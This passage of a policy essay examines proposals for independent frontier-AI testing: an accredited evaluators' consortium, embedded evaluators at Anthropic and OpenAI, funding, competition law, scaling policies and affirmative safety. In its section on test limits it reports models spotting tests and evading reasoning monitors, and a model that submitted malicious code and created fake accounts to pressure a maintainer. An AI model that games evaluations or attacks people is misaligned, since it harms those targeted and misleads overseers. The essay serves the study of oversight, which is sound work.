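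Even if every developer applied, there might not be enough testers. If ten companies each trained two systems like Meridian a year, and each system needed six teams for 231 days, the work would occupy about 76 teams all year. The six organisations of 2023 could not have supplied nearly that many, even with several teams each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect the cost of computing power to limit the number of frontier developers, and suggest recruiting academics when demand is too high. Their limit on certificates, which is meant to make testers compete, would hinder this recruitment. When there are too few testers, the consortium should certify every competent one it can find.

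## Independence, money and enforcement among evaluators

Certifying more testers would achieve little if AI companies could influence what they report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several ways to govern and fund the consortium but leave most of the choices open. Since then, companies, testers and governments have separately tried parts of the idea, most actively in the autumn of 2026.

### Who could vote

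Developers and testers could both join the consortium. If they had equal rights, companies would help write the tests for their own products, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest two kinds of membership. Members with no conflict of interest would make decisions and write standards. Members with a real or perceived conflict would be passive, which presumably means they could attend meetings and read reports but not vote.

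This rule would exclude developers, but it would also exclude many testers with ties to the laboratories. Testers also have a financial interest in the standards, because each would gain from a standard that required the kind of test it offers. If the consortium applied the rule strictly, the people who know most about testing would have no say in how it is done. It might work better to let testers vote on methods but not on fees, certificates or the results of particular tests.

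The consortium could divide responsibilities as CERN does, with member states setting budgets and broad research goals and scientists making most day-to-day decisions. Its governing body would include policymakers, academics and specialists in fields such as biology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect trouble recruiting them, because AI companies and testers also want them and can often pay more.

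If the consortium hid testers' names from developers, testers might also have to keep their specialities secret. That would be awkward for organisations that publish research to attract staff and donors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anonymity has become even less practical since 2023, because some testers now work inside the companies they examine. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a badly behaved model could sabotage its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that cannot be checked by testing the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could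 not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began with METR in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo and Transluce have published some of their terms (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

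| Evaluator and company | Length | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools and information | Its findings, though Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | Reports, with an explanation of the limits on its work |
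| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |

Testers have gained more freedom to publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which amounted to a veto (METR, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

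Redaction can still hide a great deal. METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

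Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a training method could speed up the whole industry. The consortium could avoid this problem by letting a second accredited tester read the full evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed. OpenAI has a weaker substitute, in which Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organisation that controls the company.

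The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo's main argument for embedding is that serious dangers can arise from such models. If Transluce finds such a danger, it can warn the committee but cannot tell the public, other developers or other testers. Under the 2023 proposal, the consortium would quickly pass the warning to other testers and developers.

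Apollo's staff must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report something embarrassing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that the consortium could run its own whistleblower system, which would suit this case well.

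Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

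Amodei compared the embedded evaluators in Anthropic's scheme to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

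Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Ending access just after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, though, and METR did publish a report that alarmed people in the field. The social ties closely resemble the problem that Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2023. Accreditation alone would not solve it, but the consortium could require testers to disclose such ties and assign the work to someone else.

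### Who pays the testers

Developers could fund the consortium through testers, who would charge them for each test and pass on part of the fee as dues. Governments could also subsidise the work, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that governments would threaten to cut the money to influence decisions. Another option is to combine public and private money.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also consider CERN's method, in which each member state pays according to the size of its economy but has one vote, however much it pays. They report that attempts by some large contributors to gain more influence in return for their money have largely failed.

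This arrangement may be harder to copy than they suggest. CERN's largest contributor, Germany, pays about a fifth of the budget. If the ten members of the governments' network of AI institutes funded a $100m consortium in the same way, the United States would pay a little under half and Kenya about $200,000, but each would have one vote. Congress would probably not accept that for long. Capping each contribution, perhaps at a quarter of the budget, would reduce American resentment and the consortium's dependence on American money, though the other members would have to pay more.

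Today's evaluators get their money from several sources. METR relies on donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is an exception because Anthropic pays it directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic concedes that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic's criteria for independence include not holding shares in the company under evaluation, but that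 rule would not cover a consulting firm that wants to stay on good terms with an important supplier.

A common pool of funding would protect testers from losing income when they criticize a developer. Suppose a tester earns $10m a year, $6m of it from one developer. A damning report on that developer could cost the tester 60% of its income. If every developer instead paid a compulsory levy to the consortium, and the consortium paid the testers, the criticized developer would still owe its share and the tester would lose no income.

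The industry can evidently afford independent testing, but it is difficult to get companies to give up control of the money. METR was seeking about $5m for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). If a testing team cost that much, the 76 teams needed for twenty systems like Meridian would cost $380m a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400m a year in a partnership that covers one developer.

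### Fixed prices and competition law

The consortium would choose the tester for each frontier system, so a developer could not switch to another if the tester charged too much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that prices must therefore be fixed. The consortium could also set prices to attract testers to neglected dangers.

Suppose any test costs $1m to run. Developers will pay $2m for a test of cyberattack skills, because their customers ask for one, but only $500,000 for a test of how a system might concentrate power. Every tester would specialise in cyberattacks. If the consortium set both fees at $1.5m, testers could make the same profit from either test. The consortium could raise the fee for power-concentration tests further if too few testers applied to run them.

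Agreeing on a fixed price for AI tests would be legally risky in the United States. Testers compete with one another, and an agreement among competitors on what to charge is the standard example of an illegal one, with good intentions no defence. The Supreme Court ruled against minimum fees for lawyers in 1975 and against maximum fees set by groups of doctors in 1982. In 1978 it ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction, which is almost the same argument as the one for fixing the price of AI tests.

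Gruetzemacher and colleagues note in a footnote that these laws also apply to non-profit organisations. They suggest that regulators or developers could set the prices, or that the law could make an exception. Letting developers set them would be a poor choice, because rival buyers who agree on what to pay a supplier can also break the law. A regulator would be safer if Congress gave it clear authority to set the fees. The consortium might also avoid the problem by buying the tests itself with public money, since a government can announce what it will pay for a service.

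The limited number of certificates could also cause trouble under competition law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. A consortium in which certified testers voted on whether to certify their rivals would closely resemble that board. Passive membership for testers would therefore help with both competition law and conflicts of interest, at least on questions of fees and certificates.

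### What happens after a failed test

Most of the organisations that Gruetzemacher and colleagues use as models depend on others to enforce their decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is their best example of a body that includes both auditors and the audited. It writes standards and sends its own auditors to check how well member states supervise aviation, but it cannot ground an aircraft, so it relies on pressure from countries with valuable airports. In 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, after ICAO's auditors found serious faults in Thailand's supervision.

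Private companies enforce security standards for payment cards. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council writes rules for protecting customers' data, and the card companies enforce them through contracts. A shop that ignores the rules can face charges or lose the ability to accept cards. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run an AI model that had not passed its tests. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the largest clouds, also build AI models or own shares in companies that do, so they would partly be enforcing the rules against themselves.

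Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food, can inspect a farm and withhold its label, but a country may still allow the food to be sold without the label. This works because a country can keep out falsely labelled products even if another country's rules on organic food are lax. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that AI is different because an unsafe system in a country outside the consortium could harm people in every member country. For example, a model that helps criminals attack hospitals can do so from anywhere. The researchers therefore want the consortium to have broad membership and more power than the right to withhold a certificate.

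One proposal is to combine the consortium with a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which countries would have to meet safety standards to keep their access to the international AI market. The consortium could supply the standards and inspections, and governments would control market access. Market access is probably the most realistic source of enforcement, because a developer outside the consortium would lose customers in every member country. Restricting it would have little effect on a government building AI for its own army, or on a group that gave its models away.

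### The governments' network

The international network of government AI institutes comes closest to an official version of the consortium. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which signed the Bletchley declaration, is not a member.

In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Unless institutes account for these differences, a developer could pass in one country and fail in another for reasons unrelated to safety. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

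The network's new name no longer contains the word "safety", and its recent work is mainly about testing methods. The AI Security Institute reports that members agree testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. Members have not settled how much testers should reveal about dangerous abilities or how closely to follow a common report template. Britain, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to turn the agreed points into more detailed guidance.

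This work is valuable, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought standards for reporting results might be the most urgent kind. But the network still has no binding power over testers or developers.

Adding members would make the network more representative but could slow it down. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off for scientific reports on AI. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommend a broad process at the United Nations and a smaller, faster body for the risks of advanced AI.

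The evaluators' consortium has the same problem, since its founders wanted to set standards quickly and also give poorer countries a strong voice. It could divide the work in a similar way, with a small technical committee able to change a test within days of an alarming discovery and a larger assembly deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Associations of testers and developers

Independent testers have also begun to organise themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, including which requests for access OpenAI refused. If every tester did this, readers could compare companies' terms, and a company that gave poor access would find it harder to advertise an evaluation as independent.

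AEF-1 could become one of the standards that Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted, but an association of testers cannot make a developer accept it. Developers have had a separate association, the Frontier Model Forum, since July 2023. The United States came closer to having developers and testers in one body in 2024, when a national consortium under its AI Safety Institute brought companies, universities and testers together to work on guidelines. Its members include METR. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had suggested that national consortia might be easier to set up than an international one and could later work together.

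METR has also shown how one tester can compare several developers. For a month in early 2026, it did part of the job proposed for a consortium by examining the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

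### How the consortium could fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several ways the consortium could go wrong. It could become a lobbying group if developers or testers gained too much power over it. It could write standards that nobody enforces, either because regulators ignored it or because other countries saw it as a Western club. It could also fall so far behind the newest models that its advice became irrelevant.

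The consortium does not exist, so it has not shown these weaknesses, but similar ones have appeared elsewhere. The clearest is that nobody enforces AEF-1 or the standards from the governments' network. China is not in the network, so Chinese officials could reasonably call it a club of the United States and its partners. Companies lobby governments about AI, but there is little sign that they have captured the network or the testers' forum to do so.

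Some companies could join only to learn from the others or to bend the standards in their favour. A developer can already benefit from published tests without letting outsiders in. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract the companies that need them least. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and places OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. These are the two companies that announced embedded evaluators in the autumn. The three with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are in different parts of the world, so no single government could compel them all to accept testers.

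Research consortia can also collapse when they rely too much on one member. METR is embedded at Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and ran the joint exercise with four developers. If it lost its donors or its reputation, much of the current system would suffer. The consortium could reduce this risk by training new testers and giving them real work before they are as good as METR.

The last danger is becoming a "zombie", a term the group borrows from research on international organisations for a body that still meets but makes no progress. This usually happens because its best staff have left or because member states have turned it into a political tool. The governments' network is not a zombie, since it has run tests and reached technical agreements. But its narrower purpose is mildly worrying, because an organisation can survive by avoiding the questions on which its members disagree.

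The group's six-step plan began with collecting comments. Later, a new team would write a detailed design, and the last step was to form the consortium. The NeurIPS workshop was a reasonable place to start collecting comments, but the later steps do not seem to have followed. Almost three years after the proposal, Anthropic found no common pool of money for testing, and OpenAI said that embedded evaluators still had no standards.

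### Why more companies and states might join

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that a developer's own staff were best placed to test for dangerous abilities, because unreleased systems contain new parts that outsiders would not understand. Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that states let IAEA inspectors into far more sensitive places. The comparison is imperfect, since nuclear inspectors mostly look for known materials, while AI testers often do not know what to look for. But Google had joined METR's exercise by 2026, which suggests the objection to outside testers was not decisive.

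Companies have much less to lose from the evaluators' consortium than from MAGIC. They could keep developing and selling AI, and a favorable report might reassure customers and regulators. Several have voluntarily given testers access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and others signed, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. None has volunteered to close its frontier projects and hand the work to an international laboratory.

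The earlier payoff example shows that a state may give up much less by accepting tests than by joining MAGIC. A leader with a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 would join MAGIC only if that reduced its risk by an amount worth more than 45. If testing slowed its companies slightly and lowered its chance of winning to 48%, it would lose only 2. If it would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the tests would have to lower the probability of one by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worth accepting, compared with more than 4.5 points for MAGIC. If its rivals accepted the same tests, it might give up nothing by testing.

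The consortium could also start small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a trial with a few willing testers and one developer, or a body that at first only writes standards. MAGIC could not begin with one willing company, because its ban works only if other companies stop too.

Including China would still be difficult. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that mutual distrust could prevent Western testers from examining Chinese systems properly, and Chinese testers would presumably have as much trouble getting access to OpenAI's. Each country could accredit its own testers and exchange reports, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's results. Teams with testers from both countries would be more convincing, and they could begin with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, because neither government would have to reveal a secret.

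## Whether testing can take the place of a ban

States and companies might accept the evaluators' consortium more readily than MAGIC, but this matters only if testing can prevent a disaster. Hausenloy and colleagues think testing would come too late, because a system may become dangerous before anyone audits the finished product.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their proposed consortium would review a frontier system before and during training and could trigger a joint pause.

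But a joint pause works only if developers comply, and a developer in the middle of a training run has strong reasons not to. When the invented Meridian run stopped, its developer had used about $104m of computing time and had a partly trained model it would want to finish. Denying permission before training starts would waste much less, which is a practical reason to decide early.

If nobody has found a danger, a company could carry on under the consortium's procedure, but MAGIC's supporters want it to wait until somebody has shown that the system is safe.

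### Five objections to scaling policies

Miotti's "Taking control" argues for waiting, mainly by attacking responsible scaling policies. It quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like a phrase from the lobbyists who invented "clean coal".

Miotti's main objection is that scaling policies treat a system as safe until a test shows otherwise, whereas companies in other dangerous industries must show in advance that their plans are safe. Miotti also objects that the tests are inadequate, the necessary safeguards do not exist, companies need not commit to any particular response, and nobody outside a company enforces its policy.

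The complaint about vague responses was unfair to Anthropic, which promised in its 2023 policy to take specific security measures and to pause if it could not meet them. The complaint was fairer as a criticism of scaling policies in general, since other companies were free to promise less.

Miotti was largely right about safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how to control a level 4 system. Miotti goes too far in claiming that no countermeasure exists once a model fails a test, because a developer can leave an unreleased model switched off. But the larger problem of controlling advanced models remains. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in a September 2026 essay that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for laboratories to keep scaling at full speed for long.

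The objection about enforcement has held up best. Miotti pointed out that a company could set its policy aside if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its worry that less careful rivals would carry on is a good reason for rules that bind everyone, but the change also shows that a policy offers little protection when the company can rewrite it.

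Scaling policies did have some effect. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its new model needed them, which is close to the presumption Miotti wanted. But by early 2026 the decisions were getting harder. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under level 3 safeguards, but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and might not lead to the right decision for the next major model.

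### Proving safety first

Miotti's alternative is *affirmative safety*, the rule that would apply above the danger threshold. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety before training, and government inspectors would check it. Miotti calls this "gating critical experiments".

A developer might show that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions, or that it can stop the system from ever producing certain content. Another of Miotti's examples is that the developer should know every fact the model contains, which seems hopeless for a model trained on trillions of words. Miotti offers these only as illustrations and concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

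If governments had applied this rule strictly in 2023, they would have banned all training above the danger threshold. They could have applied it more loosely, but then regulators would have had to judge incomplete evidence, much as they would under the evaluators' consortium.

Anthropic has since moved part of the way towards affirmative safety by publishing reports in which it argues that its models' risks are low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the February 2026 report. That part relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of how well its models do AI research. METR got a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, neither of which most readers had. Anthropic now has to write an argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is good enough. Under Miotti's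 rule, a regulator would decide, and would need testers with access similar to METR's to check the company's claims.

### The nuclear comparison

Miotti suggests that AI regulators could learn from nuclear safety, citing a 1986 policy statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Miotti's account, anyone who wants to develop a reactor must show that it has less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby.

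This seems to be a mistaken paraphrase. The NRC summarises the goal as follows: the risk of dying from cancer because of a nuclear plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If cancer kills 200 of the 100,000 people near a plant each year, the plant should add no more than 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

The difference matters most for rare disasters. Miotti's version would allow a reactor with a 0.05% yearly chance of an accident that gave everyone nearby a fatal cancer. That added risk would be 250 times the actual goal's limit. Miotti is also wrong to present the policy statement as a test that every developer must pass. The NRC notes that it "was not a regulation", although it influenced later rules and decisions.

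The history of nuclear regulation is more useful here than the number. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) explains that no one had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until October 1975, when dozens of American reactors were already running. Until then, engineers made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and built in several layers of protection, and regulators judged whether this gave reasonable assurance that the public faced no "undue risk".

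This history partly supports Miotti, because regulators demanded evidence of safety long before anyone could measure the risk. But the regulators' approach began with an attempt to identify every possible accident. Miotti rejects tests for dangerous abilities partly because nobody has a complete list of them, and without that list a developer would also struggle to make a convincing case that its system is safe.

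Very low risks are hard to prove, even for nuclear reactors. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed that large-scale melting of a reactor's fuel should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. They doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower rate, because of sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures, so they proposed a separate limit on how often a melted core should release a lot of radiation. An AI regulator could similarly require both evidence that a system is unlikely to go wrong and a tested plan for containing it if it does.

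### What passing a test can show

A test is most informative when it finds a danger. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the tester knows that it can. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor instructions, or the model may have held back.

An invented example shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose 10% of new systems are dangerous, and tests catch 80% of those but also wrongly fail 10% of safe systems. Of the systems that pass, 2.4% are still dangerous. A consortium that stops only the systems that fail would let every passing system proceed, while a regulator who requires a risk below 1% would refuse them on the same evidence. To reduce the risk to one in 10,000, the tests would have to catch more than 99.9% of dangerous systems.

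Tests become less reliable when models can recognise them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have probably become better at this since. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

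If half of the dangerous systems in the example recognised the tests and behaved well, 6.9% of the systems that passed would be dangerous. Since the risk was 10% before testing, the regulator would learn very little from a pass.

An accident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

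The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Testers therefore cannot rely on what a model says about its own conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

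More realistic tests would help, but they can also be more dangerous because they may use real targets. Testers could instead watch how a model behaves when a company's own staff use it for ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But much of that evidence would arrive after training, so Hausenloy and colleagues' objection would still apply. MAGIC's scientists would have the same difficulty with their own systems, so giving MAGIC a monopoly would not remove the need for better tests.

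### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree in advance on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to stop at each limit until they demonstrated sufficient safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Pachocki had suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements, and keeping each in place until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

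The proposal incorporates much of Miotti's argument about the burden of proof, since a developer could not pass a limit just because nobody had found a danger. But OpenAI wants several developers to remain, and says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Its aim of building an automated AI researcher would also make restraint harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports this aim alongside OpenAI's call to slow frontier development when needed.

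Downes's 2026 commentary *People must remain in control of the future* dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if companies decide for themselves when they have reached a milestone, but too harsh if somebody independent decides. Pachocki's September essay called for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. It didn't specify a numerical threshold that would trigger a pause or how long a pause would last.

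Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, but argued that a limit on loss alone could stop the wrong models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower for overall ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

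Kaplan also warned that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Some evidence supports his concern about pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has found signs that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover much of what loss misses, but a model good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability from the people measuring it.

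Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a perplexity limit worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow development. They agree that developers could cheat, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so scores badly on ordinary text. But they think a promise to write a convincing safety case would be easier to game, because perplexity is at least a definite number. The ease of gaming safety cases is a serious problem for affirmative safety, which depends on a regulator being able to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

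A perplexity limit would also slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied downloadable reasoning models. At a given perplexity, these models improved about half as fast as the best of them did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, with a plausible range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the finding would apply to those models, especially once a limit had pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

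### Accredited evaluators between the thresholds

Governments could combine testing with a ban. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Dario Amodei now wants legislation to include both outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The MAGIC texts allow for testing. Hausenloy and colleagues call for regular audits of training runs between the two thresholds, and Miotti proposes that MAGIC-certified regulators review the developers' evidence. The evaluators' consortium could supply the accredited testers these regulators would need.

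A developer would submit its safety case before training, and the consortium would assign testers to look for mistakes in it. If the regulator approved the run, the testers would test the model each time the model's training compute quadrupled, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The upper threshold is a thousand times the lower one, so a model that grew from one to the other would go through about five rounds of tests. After an alarming result, the regulator could order a pause without the developer's consent.

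The same testers could examine MAGIC's own systems above the upper threshold, if MAGIC let them into its secure facility. Their findings could also help MAGIC set the thresholds. If they kept finding dangerous abilities in smaller models, MAGIC could justify lowering the cap without relying on estimates of algorithmic progress.

This arrangement would not settle whether a company should be able to train a model above the upper threshold if it passed every test. The answer depends partly on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. Regular tests should give some warning if these abilities grow gradually, but if they can appear between one test and the next, only a limit set well below the dangerous level would help.

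The acceptable level of risk also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad as a successful system would be good should accept any risk below about 9%. Someone who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad should refuse any risk above about 0.1%. If the testers put the risk at 2.4%, the first person would approve the training run and the second would forbid it, even if both trusted the tests completely.
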